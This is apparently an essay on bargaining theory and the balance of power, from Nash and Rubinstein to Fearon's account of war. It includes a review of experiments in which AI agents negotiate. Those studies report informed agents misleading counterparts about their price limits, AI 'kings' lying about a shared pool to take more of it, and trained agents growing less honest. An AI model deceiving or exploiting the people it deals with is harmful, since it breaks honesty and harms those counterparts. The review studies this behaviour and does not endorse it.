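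Something similar happens when the alternative is to form a coalition with others in a larger group. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) derive a version of Nash's rule in which such threats limit the bargain, but the parties still measure their gains from the disagreement point. So an agent with a good alternative may get no more than one with a mediocre alternative, if neither alternative is better than the deal already on offer.

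### Patience

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, the Israeli economist Ariel Rubinstein (1982) described the haggling itself. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer. They take turns until somebody accepts, and both lose by waiting. Rubinstein looked for equilibria in which each player's plan is the best response to the other's at every point in the game, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

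When the cost of waiting takes the form of discounting, the solution is short. Let d1 be the first proposer's discount factor and d2 the responder's. Write x for the share that the first proposer keeps, and y for the share that the responder would keep if it were her turn to propose. The responder accepts an offer only if it is worth as much to her as waiting one period for y, so the proposer offers exactly that, and 1 − x = d2·y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = d1·x. Putting the two equations together gives

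x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets about 0.53 of the pie, a small reward for going first. If the responder's factor is 0.95 and the proposer's is still 0.9, the proposer gets only about 0.34. The players agree at once, but the split depends on how well each could tolerate delay. If they can exchange offers very quickly, the advantage of going first disappears, and a player who is twice as impatient as the other gets a third of the pie.

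Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount with each round of delay instead of discounting. If the first proposer loses even slightly less per round than the responder, he gets the entire pie in the only equilibrium. It is hard to believe real people would divide it this way, but the result shows how much can depend on a small difference in staying power, which counting weapons would not reveal.

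Neither bargainer in Rubinstein's model can use force. A widow who owns the last house on a building site and is in no hurry to move can get an excellent price from a developer with a large loan. He has bulldozers and lawyers, but he pays interest every month the talks continue, while waiting costs her nothing.

Force can still make someone impatient. The Spartan blockade of Athens did this, since every week without grain made the Athenians readier to accept terms. A rich agent can also usually wait longer than a poor one, so patience and power often go together. And when the parties can harm each other during the talks, Rubinstein's formula may fail. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) lets the players' earnings in each period of disagreement depend on how they act towards each other in that period, and shows that there can be many equilibria where Rubinstein's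 model had one. Patience then narrows down the outcome much less.

### Commitment

The American economist Thomas Schelling thought phrases like "bargaining power" and "bargaining strength" were misleading. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he argued that intelligence, money and military force can be handicaps in a negotiation, and that the advantage often goes to whoever can make himself unable to give way. He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it at work continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

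His main example is a man who wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The man would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would go higher. So he makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, counting the lost bet, and the seller can see that he will refuse it. The seller's best choice is then to take the $16,000, so the buyer gains by making one of his own options worse.

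Commitment of this kind is often easier for the weak. Schelling points out that a government too weak to collect taxes or defend itself may receive help that its allies would refuse to a more capable government. It does not have to threaten anyone, because everyone knows it will collapse unless somebody pays, and its allies would rather pay than let that happen. A strong government would have to explain why it could not raise the money itself. Schelling makes the same point about a man at the door who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and who is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

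This changes what counts as a good threat. Under Nash's rule, a threat that would hurt the threatener more than the victim makes the threatener's terms worse. Schelling says that a driver may successfully threaten to smash an old car with a new one if the other driver believes him. The results differ because Nash's parties commit to their threats but can still bargain over the terms, while Schelling's driver has also committed to a demand, which leaves the driver of the old car only the choice to yield or be hit.

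Schelling knew that the tactic has weaknesses. The seller of the house might find the third party and offer him a modest sum to cancel the bet. Or the seller might commit himself first, to $19,000. If the two men bargain by letter, both may post binding offers before either has read the other's, and then there is no sale. Governments can get stuck in the same way. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of formal models, gives the example of Britain and France in the 1750s. Both sent expeditions and built forts to claim the Ohio valley. Local commanders clashed, neither side could find a way to back down, and the two countries went to war although neither government had wanted to.

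The risk of breakdown can also work against the side that is doing better. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, being tough makes the talks more likely to collapse, and the side with the bigger share loses more if they do. That side therefore has less reason to be tough, which pushes the split back towards equal shares.

Defenders of the outcome reading could call all four kinds of leverage power, just as they could call usefulness power. But Schelling wrote that the advantage does go to the strong if strength means only that "negotiations are won by those who win".

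### Compromise between value systems

These models usually concern money or territory. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applies them to groups that disagree about what is good. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want to prevent the suffering of wild animals even if that means eliminating most habitats. The two are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will be able to impose its values on the future. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0.

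If the sides are evenly matched, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 50 from the race. The ecologists care more about the variety of species and large, majestic animals than about the number of termites, so the welfarists could remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. If the ecologists consider this arrangement 60 per cent as good as victory, both sides get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

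Tomasik then gives the ecologists an 80 per cent chance of winning and the welfarists 20. To find a settlement he needs to know which combinations are possible, and for illustration he assumes that the ecologists can get 100 minus a hundredth of the square of whatever the welfarists get. On this curve Nash's rule gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88. The welfarists do much worse than they would with even odds, when the same curve would give them about 61. Yet they gain 14 over what they could expect from the race, and the ecologists gain only 8. (This doesn't mean that the weaker side got the better of the deal. Each side measures its gains on a scale of its own, and Nash's first condition was that the choice of scale makes no difference.)

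Tomasik concludes from this that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", and he calls the result "might makes right". He doesn't welcome it but sees no way to avoid it. He uses "power" to mean roughly each side's chance of winning if it kept fighting, taking into account its prospects for growth. A small but fast-growing movement should therefore hesitate to settle early, as the founders of a promising company might hesitate to sell it.

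His own examples show that the weighting by power is looser than the slogan suggests. If an agent that wants only paperclips has twice the power of one that wants only staples, and their goals have nothing in common, the paperclip agent gets two thirds of the resources. But if somebody designs a staple with room for a paperclip inside it, the staple agent can offer to put paperclips in its staples in return for more than a third of the resources, and both agents get more of what they want. The staple agent gets better terms because it has become more useful, even though its power to fight hasn't changed.

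Some agents would rather fight than compromise. Suppose an agent thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would be worth only a quarter as much to it as all matter, so it prefers a 50 per cent chance of getting everything. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. People with sacred values are more common, and an offer of money often makes them less willing to compromise, although they may trade one sacred value for another.

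### A fair rule or a stable one

There is a good argument that power-weighted bargains are stable. Baliga and Sjöström consider two sides that could fight over a divisible resource, with the winner taking all of it. Suppose both sides know the balance of power, fighting harms both, and neither gains by striking first. If each side's share equals its chance of winning, neither has a reason to attack, so the peace needs no court or treaty to enforce it. Under an equal split, a much stronger side may have a reason to attack.

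But because fighting wastes something, there is normally a range of stable divisions that both sides prefer to it. In Tomasik's case of 80 and 20, the welfarists could get anything from 20 to almost 45 without giving either side a reason to return to the race. He says every division in that range is an equilibrium, since a side that demanded more would only wreck the deal. Under Nash's rule, the welfarists would get 34. A custom of meeting halfway, or a stubborn negotiator, might lead to 25 or 40 instead, which would be just as stable.

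The rule is arguably fair as well. Nash describes his solution as a "fair bargain". Everyone does better under it than by fighting, and a party that gave up an 80 per cent chance of victory for an equal share would be making a large sacrifice that it owes to nobody. Two sides in identical positions also get identical gains. And where a group's power comes mainly from how many people support it, weighting by power is similar to counting votes.

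These arguments are persuasive only when nobody can object to the disagreement point. Nash says that his symmetry condition expresses equal skill in bargaining, which is not a moral idea. Two neighbours who could each earn an honest living alone, and who share equally what they gain by working together, have probably been fair to each other. But if one of them buys a cannon, the other would have less without a deal, and under the rule, the cannon's owner then gets a larger share for being ready to fire it. Gauthier meant to exclude this by banning coercive gains from the bargain, but someone who adopts his ban is no longer weighting by power.

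Tomasik gives an example that shows this, perhaps unintentionally. A farmer called Joe believes that African Americans should be slaves and doesn't want his mind changed. Tomasik says a power-weighted compromise would give Joe's view less than 1 per cent, because opponents of slavery are now much stronger. Most people will be happy with that result, but the same rule would have given the slaves next to nothing two and a half centuries ago, when slaveholders had the armies and the legislatures.

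## How AI agents of unequal strength bargain in experiments

Nash assumed that both parties to a bargain calculate perfectly and haggle equally well, so his theory doesn't cover cases where one is better at it. Experiments with AI agents can help, because an experimenter can make one agent stronger than another in a chosen respect and then run the same negotiation hundreds of times. Most of the agents are large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Researchers have given some agents an advantage in capability, patience, outside alternatives, information, or control over something that every agent needs.

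### Capability

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings for them. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone, and one bought the employee it represented a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

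The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, represented every participant. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants brought in and exchanged goods for only one market, an all-Opus one in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They learned which market was real, and how the markets differed, only after answering a survey.

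In the mixed markets, participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For items that sold in more than one of the four markets, Anthropic estimated that Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each difference is roughly an eighth of the price. One of the largest gaps was for a broken folding bicycle, which sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

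The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

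Asking for an aggressive agent made no measurable difference either. Sellers who asked for one got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic adjusted for this. Buyers who asked for one did not pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant told his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did.

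Opus agents did better because they were better hagglers. They could not take or destroy anything, and they could withhold only what a Haiku agent in their place could have withheld. The disagreement point was the same for both models, since an owner whose agent made no deal kept the goods. A defender of the outcome reading could count skill as power, since anyone could have checked before the market opened which model was more capable, but this gives little support to the view that military force decides outcomes. The evidence is also limited because the participants were volunteers from a single company, and many of them were glad to be rid of the things they traded.

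A much larger experiment suggests that the more capable agent does not always win. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity and price of a product that the buyer would resell. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. They took turns making proposals, and both got nothing if they did not agree within ten rounds.

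Among OpenAI's models, the more capable one did better both as buyer and as seller. When GPT-5-mini was selling, a buyer using the same model got 41.9 per cent of the gains from the deal, and a buyer using the stronger GPT-5.2 got 52.3 per cent. When GPT-5.2 was selling, the same two buyers got 35.2 and 37.9 per cent. The buyer gets a smaller share when both sides use GPT-5.2 than when both use GPT-5-mini because the seller is also stronger.

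Capability was a poor predictor of how agents from different companies split the gains. The best models from all three companies bargained competently, each realising more than 98 per cent of the possible gains when paired with a copy of itself. Yet Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3 per cent of the gains when it sold to the other two, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 47.9 per cent as a seller. Gemini tended to open by claiming between 82 and 92 per cent. Qwen, as a seller, tended to add a margin to its costs and wait. Liang and Xu do not claim to have shown that these habits caused the difference, but the habits probably contributed to it.

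More capable models reliably avoided contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest models from the three companies, taken together, agreed to such contracts in 19.2 per cent of their negotiations, although their instructions told them to refuse. The best models never did so when they bargained with copies of themselves, and did so only three times in 1,440 negotiations with one another, always with Qwen3-Max as the seller. A weak agent may therefore do badly because of its own arithmetic errors, whether or not a stronger agent is pressing it.

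### Patience and alternatives

Liang and Xu also varied patience, by telling both agents what each side's discount factor was. This affected the division much more than capability did. Of the variation in the buyer's share that the main factors in the experiment could explain, patience accounted for 90 per cent and the level of the model for 8. (All the factors together explained only about 15 per cent of the total variation, so a great deal about any particular bargain depended on something else.)

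The more patient side got more, as Rubinstein's theory predicts, but its advantage was smaller than predicted. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer should have got about 13 per cent in equilibrium, but the AI buyers got 40 per cent. With the two factors reversed, the buyer should have got about 91 per cent, but the AI buyers got 71 per cent. All nine models agreed to splits that were closer to equal than the equilibrium.

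An owner can also instruct an agent to bargain as if delay hurt the owner more or less than it does. When delay was moderately harmful to the owner, with a true discount factor of 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if their instructions gave the figure as 0.9. However, the experimenters gave both agents the figures as facts, and neither had any reason to doubt them. In a real negotiation, every seller would claim to be able to wait, and a sensible buyer would want evidence.

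Experiments on outside alternatives have had stranger results. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models play both sides in the sale of a house. The house was worth at most $235,000 to the buyer and at least $225,000 to the seller, and people who negotiated over it in an earlier study typically settled at $230,000. The team changed the models' instructions to make one or both parties strong or weak. A strong party had a good alternative to the deal and plenty of time, while a weak one had a poor alternative and a deadline.

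The agents mostly ignored differences in bargaining strength. With GPT-4.1-nano, the median price was $235,000 whether the seller was strong or weak, and whether the buyer was strong or weak. With o4-mini, strong sellers typically got less ($226,300) than weak ones ($235,000). Shah and colleagues found that agents tended to make sharper concessions when they were strong than when they were weak.

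Bargaining theory can explain some of this, because an alternative worse than the deal on offer doesn't necessarily change the terms. But it doesn't explain why a seller would do $8,700 better by being desperate. These agents failed to use their leverage, so their results don't show that leverage is useless. Similarly, a tenant who forgets that a cheaper flat is available might agree to a rent increase, even though the flat could have helped her negotiate.

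Shah and colleagues also say that better models do not negotiate better. Four small models from one company are weak evidence for that, and the gap between Opus and Haiku suggests the opposite.

### Information

Knowing the other side's limit should be an advantage. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $2 for a bag of rice and a seller would accept as little as $1. If the seller knows the buyer's limit but the buyer can only guess the seller's, one would expect a price close to $2.

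In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had AI agents bargain over ten cheap goods, including rice, soap and tinned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent each other a message and a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the price halfway between the two. Sometimes both agents knew both price limits, sometimes only one did, and sometimes each knew only its own. The team ran 320 negotiations with each of five models, using the same model on both sides.

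With all five models, the uninformed agent took most of the gains, between 58 and 70 per cent, whether it was buying or selling. In the rice example, an uninformed buyer using Claude Sonnet 4.6 would pay an informed seller about $1.29 on average. The result also held for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are much more advanced than the models in the house sale, so it is hard to explain by lack of intelligence alone.

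Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed agent opened with an extreme offer and the informed one made concessions towards it. If they are right, this is a new form of Schelling's point about weakness, because an agent that cannot see how unreasonable its offer is may hold out longer than one that can.

The informed agents mostly misled the uninformed ones about their own limits without quite lying, so excessive honesty does not explain why they did worse. Another model, acting as a judge, scored their statements about those limits from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest), and they averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. The uninformed agents were inclined to believe them and still came out ahead.

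Informed agents may be more successful in other settings. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count the exploitation of private information among the dangers of letting AI agents deal with one another. An agent that knows its counterpart's constraints can set its offers to extract as much as possible. They also report that telling agents to behave fairly or not to collude was often not enough when exploiting others benefited them and nothing in the environment prevented it. The dishonesty of the informed rice sellers fits this finding, but the prices they got show that an agent can try to exploit another and still get the worse deal.

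### Control of a shared resource

Agents in all these negotiations could refuse a deal, but they could not simply take what they wanted. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes experiments in which one agent could. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds and decide in each round how much to take. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the original $120, but if they leave less than $12, the pool is gone for good.

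An agent earns a third of every dollar it takes and a quarter of every dollar left in the pool. Taking an extra $12 therefore earns it $4 and loses it $3, for a net gain of $1, while the other three agents lose $9 in total. In a final round, a selfish agent should take everything it can. Doing so earlier would give up many rounds of income for a very small gain.

The game has four versions:

- Four equal citizens decide at the same time, and each can take up to $30.
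- Three workers decide first. A boss sees what they took and then decides, with the same limit of $30.
- Three peasants decide first, and a king can then take anything up to the whole of what is left.
- The king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants decide, and can lie about it.

Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models, using the same model for all four roles. The table shows what share the boss or king took of what the others had left, averaged over the rounds. The last column shows how many rounds the pool survived on average in the ordinary king game.

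| Model | Boss | King | King who can lie | Rounds survived under a king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 30% | 48% | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 | 37% | 38% | 59% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36% | 40% | 87% | 2.0 |
| o3 | 18% | 42% | 21% | 7.2 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 90% | 80% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 26% | 30% | 11.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
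| Grok-4.1 | 42% | 48% | 100% | 2.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 22% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 35% | 15% | 52% | 12.0 |

When the agents were equals, ten of the eleven models kept the pool from collapsing for all twelve rounds in every run, and the four agents earned almost the same. Borah scores equality on a scale where 1 means everyone earned the same and 0.25 means one of the four earned everything. On average, the score fell by 4.3 per cent with a boss, 14.6 per cent with a king and 28.6 per cent with a king who could lie. In the six models for which Borah counted the lies, kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually too low, so that the peasants would take less. The lies did not make the pool collapse detectably sooner, but they increased the king's share of it.

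As the outcome reading predicts, nobody could stop the king, and most kings took what they wanted from the pool. But having complete control made them poorer than they would have been among equals. With Grok-4.1, a king who could lie took the whole pool at once and earned $40, while the peasants got nothing. An ordinary citizen in Grok's game of equals earned $230. In seven of the eleven models, all four agents together earned less under an ordinary king than a single citizen earned on average among equals.

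Gemini-3.1-Flash shows the opposite pattern. In every round, its peasants took more than an equal share of what the pool could sustain. Its king, who could have taken everything, exceeded an equal share in only one of the twelve rounds. The peasants moved first, so the king could preserve the pool only by taking less to offset their excess. This fits Schelling's account of commitment, since the peasants had committed themselves and left the more powerful king to choose between giving way and letting the pool collapse.

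The models that played greedy kings had the relevant knowledge. When Borah asked six of the models separate questions about whether to grab everything now or take less for longer, they answered at least 92 per cent correctly. The word "king" does not seem to cause the greed, since two of the models behaved in much the same way when the instructions called the king "Agent D".

The design comes from an experiment with people by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker. Each group played only once, so a selfish king would have gained most by taking everything, but human kings took about $18 on average. GPT-4o-mini's kings took about $73 in the first round, even though such greed was unprofitable with eleven rounds still to play.

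The experiment shows little about how the weak might defend themselves, because the peasants could not talk to each other, punish the king or unite against him. Five runs of one model playing against itself are also weak evidence, especially since Borah used a setting that removes most of the randomness from the models' replies. In several cases, all five runs came out the same.

### Agents that bargain for profit

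If the claim is that power must decide the terms, even a few cases like the informed sellers who got less and the desperate ones who got more count against it. But they are poor evidence about agents that pursue their goals relentlessly. Companies train these models to be helpful and agreeable to users, and most of the agents in these experiments had no further training in making a profit. GPT-5.2 often reasoned about what would be a fair split. An equal division between two such agents may reflect their agreeableness more than their strength, and we can learn little from it about how they would bargain if the stakes were much higher.

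Training in good manners cannot be the whole explanation. Liang and Xu point out that if such training had the same effect everywhere, models from different companies should lean in the same direction. But buyers got 70 per cent of the gains on average when Alibaba's models bargained with copies of themselves, and 40 per cent when OpenAI's did. The companies may have unintentionally trained their models into different habits. A habit of favouring either buyers or sellers can hide the effect of a good alternative to the deal or a useful piece of information.

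Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by trial and error to pursue only money, rewarding it for its share of the gains and giving it nothing if there was no deal. A trained buyer moved the price in its own favour by 45 per cent of the available gains in the situation it had trained for, where it had access to the seller's limit but the seller did not have access to the buyer's. Trained sellers moved the price in their favour by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the training method. With the more effective method, the average price was higher than the most the buyer should have been willing to pay. The trained agents also became less honest, although nobody had rewarded them for lying.

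This result comes from only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, but it suggests that an agent's failure to exploit an advantage can disappear quickly once training rewards it for succeeding. If so, a company that counts on other companies' agents not to exploit their advantages depends on how those companies choose to train them.

Harder bargaining does not always favour the strong. The trained agents did well against untrained ones, but when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a single model to play both roles against itself, the agents learned to push for better terms without learning when to stop. The price moved in the seller's favour, the agents closed fewer deals, and in some conditions they lost up to 14 per cent of the total gains.

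Unlike most of Borah's kings, one who was better at pursuing his own interests would have preserved the pool until the end and then taken what he could. GPT-4o's king came close to this. He typically took about $20 a round for eleven rounds, little enough for the pool to recover each time. In the twelfth he took about $75, explaining that he no longer needed to think about sustainability.

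## The cost of ignoring the balance of power

Borah's kings could take money from the peasants without a fight, but when one agent tries to take what another holds, the attempt usually kills soldiers, uses up money or ruins goods on both sides. The best argument for premise 3, that agents and settlements that disregard power suffer waste or elimination, starts from these losses. The political scientist James Fearon developed the argument for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), but it applies to any agents that can either fight over something or divide it.

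### The bargaining range

Fearon argues that an explanation of a war has to include a reason why the two sides could not agree on terms that both preferred to fighting. Both sides knew before the war that fighting would bring losses, and afterward both can see that they would have done better to agree on the same result beforehand and avoid those losses. It is therefore not enough to say that no world government prevented the war, or that the attacker expected to gain more than it lost.

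Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and the winner of a war takes all of it. The stronger side wins with probability p. War costs the stronger side a and the weaker side b, counting each cost as a share of the prize. On average, war then gives the stronger side p − a and the weaker side 1 − p − b. If they settle and the stronger side gets x, the weaker side gets 1 − x. The stronger side prefers the settlement when x is greater than p − a. The weaker side prefers it when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which means that x is less than p + b. So both prefer to settle whenever

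p − a < x < p + b.

These divisions make up the *bargaining range*. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war, so there is room for a deal as long as fighting costs either side anything.

If the stronger side has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize by fighting, then war is worth 70 per cent of the prize to the stronger side and 10 per cent to the weaker. Both therefore prefer any settlement that gives the stronger side between 70 and 90 per cent of the prize.

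Now suppose a treaty divides the prize equally. The stronger side gets 0.5 by keeping the treaty and 0.7 on average by breaking it, so it has a reason to attack. If it attacks, the war destroys 0.2 of the value, and the weaker side has an 80 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. A split of 0.75 and 0.25 would have given the stronger side slightly more than it could expect from war, and the weaker side two and a half times what it could expect. In this case, those who call the equal treaty wasteful and dangerous are right.

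The treaty does not cause the war by itself, however. The stronger side could first ask for better terms, and a weaker side that understood its position would rather accept 0.25 than fight. War follows only if the weaker side refuses to take less than half. The stronger side can also make the opposite mistake. If it insists on 0.95, it leaves its opponent with 0.05, which is less than the opponent can expect from fighting. An agent can therefore lose by overestimating what its own strength will bring, as well as by ignoring another agent's strength.

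Fearon needs three assumptions to show that the range exists. Each side must have a true probability of winning, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can prefer an even chance of winning everything to a guaranteed half. And the two sides must be able to divide the prize.

The second assumption fails for agents like the one in Tomasik's example, which values a happy brain by the square of its size. If two such agents are evenly matched and each loses a tenth of the value it places on the whole prize by fighting, war is worth 40 per cent of that value to each. Each would need about 63 per cent of the prize to do as well from a settlement, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon thinks few leaders have been like this, with Hitler as a possible exception.

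He also doubts that prizes are often impossible to divide, because money or concessions on other matters can usually make up the difference. As late as 1898, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among their families. But before the Franco-Prussian war, doubtless nobody thought of having the two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns as king. This would have violated too many conventions to work, so custom rather than the balance of power ruled out a peaceful compromise.

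### What the range leaves open

In the main example, the weaker side can get any share from 0.1 to 0.3 without giving either side a reason to fight. The odds of winning do not determine where in this threefold range its share falls. Nash's rule would give it 0.2. If the stronger side can seize what it wants and leave the weaker side only the choice between accepting and fighting, the weaker side will get just over 0.1, as Fearon shows. If the weaker side can move first, it can get just under 0.3. Custom or a sense of fairness could also settle on any share in between, as in Tomasik's compromise.

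The room for custom or fairness in a settlement depends on how much damage war would do. The table shows the possible settlements when the stronger side has an 80 per cent chance of winning and war would do equal damage to both sides.

| Cost of war to each side | Stronger side's share | Weaker side's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
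| 0.5 | 0.3 to 1 | 0 to 0.7 |

When war does little damage, each side's share has to stay close to its odds of winning. When each side would lose 0.3 by fighting, the stronger side no longer gains by attacking an equal split. When each would lose 0.5, even a settlement that gives the weaker side more than two thirds can last. The outcome reading is therefore most accurate when fighting does little damage, and it becomes less informative as weapons become more destructive.

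Costly wars do not necessarily favour the weak, since in the last two rows the weaker side would also rather hand over everything than fight. The weaker side benefits when war is costly mainly for its opponent. If war would cost the stronger side 0.4 and the weaker side only 0.05, the weaker side gets at least 0.15 and perhaps as much as 0.6.

In the model, each side's costs of war are relative to how much it wants the prize. Suppose a large country would quite like to own a valley, and a small country's people live in it. If each would lose a thousand soldiers in a war, that loss is much larger relative to the valley's value for the large country than for the small one. An observer who knew the size of both armies but not how much each side wanted the valley could badly misjudge the settlement.

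A settlement that both sides would accept may still be unjust. The range of such settlements is the same whether the stronger side is recovering stolen land or stealing it, provided each side's chance of winning and expected losses are the same. But beliefs about justice can affect the terms, because people who think they are defending their own homes may put up with losses that they would not accept for somebody else's. If the weaker side believes this, war deters it less, and the least it will accept rises.

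### Why agents who attend to power still fight

Agents who study the balance of power carefully sometimes fight anyway, and Fearon explains why. In one of his examples, two sides are bargaining over $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If both believe the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. But if each side is certain it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 can give them both that much.

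Rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of the odds, so a disagreement like this has to come from something only one side knows. Secrets can cause a war even if both sides agree about the odds. Suppose the stronger side has an 80 per cent chance of winning and a cost of 0.1, as before, but doesn't know whether war would cost its opponent 0.05 or 0.15. To avoid war, a determined opponent, with the lower cost, will give up as much as 0.85 of the prize, while a reluctant one will give up as much as 0.95.

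The stronger side can safely demand 0.85. If it demands 0.95, a reluctant opponent will concede but a determined one will fight, and war is worth only 0.7 to the stronger side. If it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its opponent is reluctant, the larger demand is worth 0.875 on average. That is more than 0.85, so it does best to make the larger demand and accept a 30 per cent risk of war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that this kind of uncertainty makes the outbreak of any particular war partly a matter of chance. On this view, Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient.

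The stronger side would learn nothing by asking whether its opponent is determined, because a reluctant opponent would also say yes to face a smaller demand. To be convincing, a side has to do something that a bluffer would hesitate to do, such as mobilising its army, and this can itself lead to war.

Fearon finds the same difficulty in July 1914, after Germany's leaders had secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, because the Germans knew that Russia had a reason to give it even if it was bluffing. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor concealed how strongly he supported Austria, and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, so that Germany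 would not look like the aggressor. The British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

Before the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan, Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. He had better information, since Japanese spies had studied the Russian forces in the region and few foreigners knew how much the Japanese army had improved. The Tsar's government did not want a war in Asia, but it refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because it thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan could not correct this belief by praising its own troops. It might have done so by explaining how it planned to win, but then the plan might not have worked.

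The Russians had hardly ignored the balance of power. They relied on it, got it wrong and lost the war.

Baliga and Sjöström explain why secrets about strength are especially troublesome. If only the costs of fighting are secret, a mediator can propose a split that matches each side's odds of winning, and both sides will accept it, whatever their costs. If strength is secret, there may be no procedure that guarantees peace.

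For example, suppose each of two sides is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each knows only its own strength. A strong side beats a weak one nine times in ten, and equally matched sides have even odds. A strong side that knows nothing about its opponent therefore has a 70 per cent chance of winning. If fighting would lose it the equivalent of 5 per cent of what is at stake, it will not settle for less than 65 per cent on average. A mediator cannot guarantee peace by giving this much only to sides that say they are strong, because weak sides would say so too, and the two shares would add up to more than the whole. A weak side will admit its weakness only if claiming to be strong brings some risk of war.

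Now let war cost each side 0.25. A strong side then expects 0.45 from fighting, so strong and weak sides alike will accept an equal split. Neither has to reveal anything. A rule that gave more to the stronger side would give the weak a reason to lie again, and the mediator would need the risk of war to keep them honest. So a settlement that disregards power can be safer than one that follows it, contrary to premise 3. (This works only as long as the secrets last. A strong side that discovered its opponent was weak could expect 0.65 from attacking.)

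Fearon's other main explanation for war is the *commitment problem*, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that secrets and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops artificial superintelligence.

### Whether imbalance itself causes war

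The argument so far gives no reason to expect more wars between unequal sides than between equal ones. A side with only a 5 per cent chance of winning can still make a deal, though a poor one. But some political scientists think a large imbalance makes war more likely, which would count against the hope that clear superiority settles disputes peacefully.

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) observes that states usually make demands of much weaker opponents, and that the threats behind these demands often fail. Sechser argues that weak states resist because giving in may make them look like easy targets for later demands. A weak state will still give in if the stronger state asks for less or compensates it enough. But the stronger state has to know how much is enough, and Sechser argues that military strength adds to the information problems that make this hard to judge. Fearon had used a similar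 idea to explain why Finland fought the Soviet Union and the Chechens fought Russia. They were unlikely to win, but they could gain a reputation for being hard to subdue.

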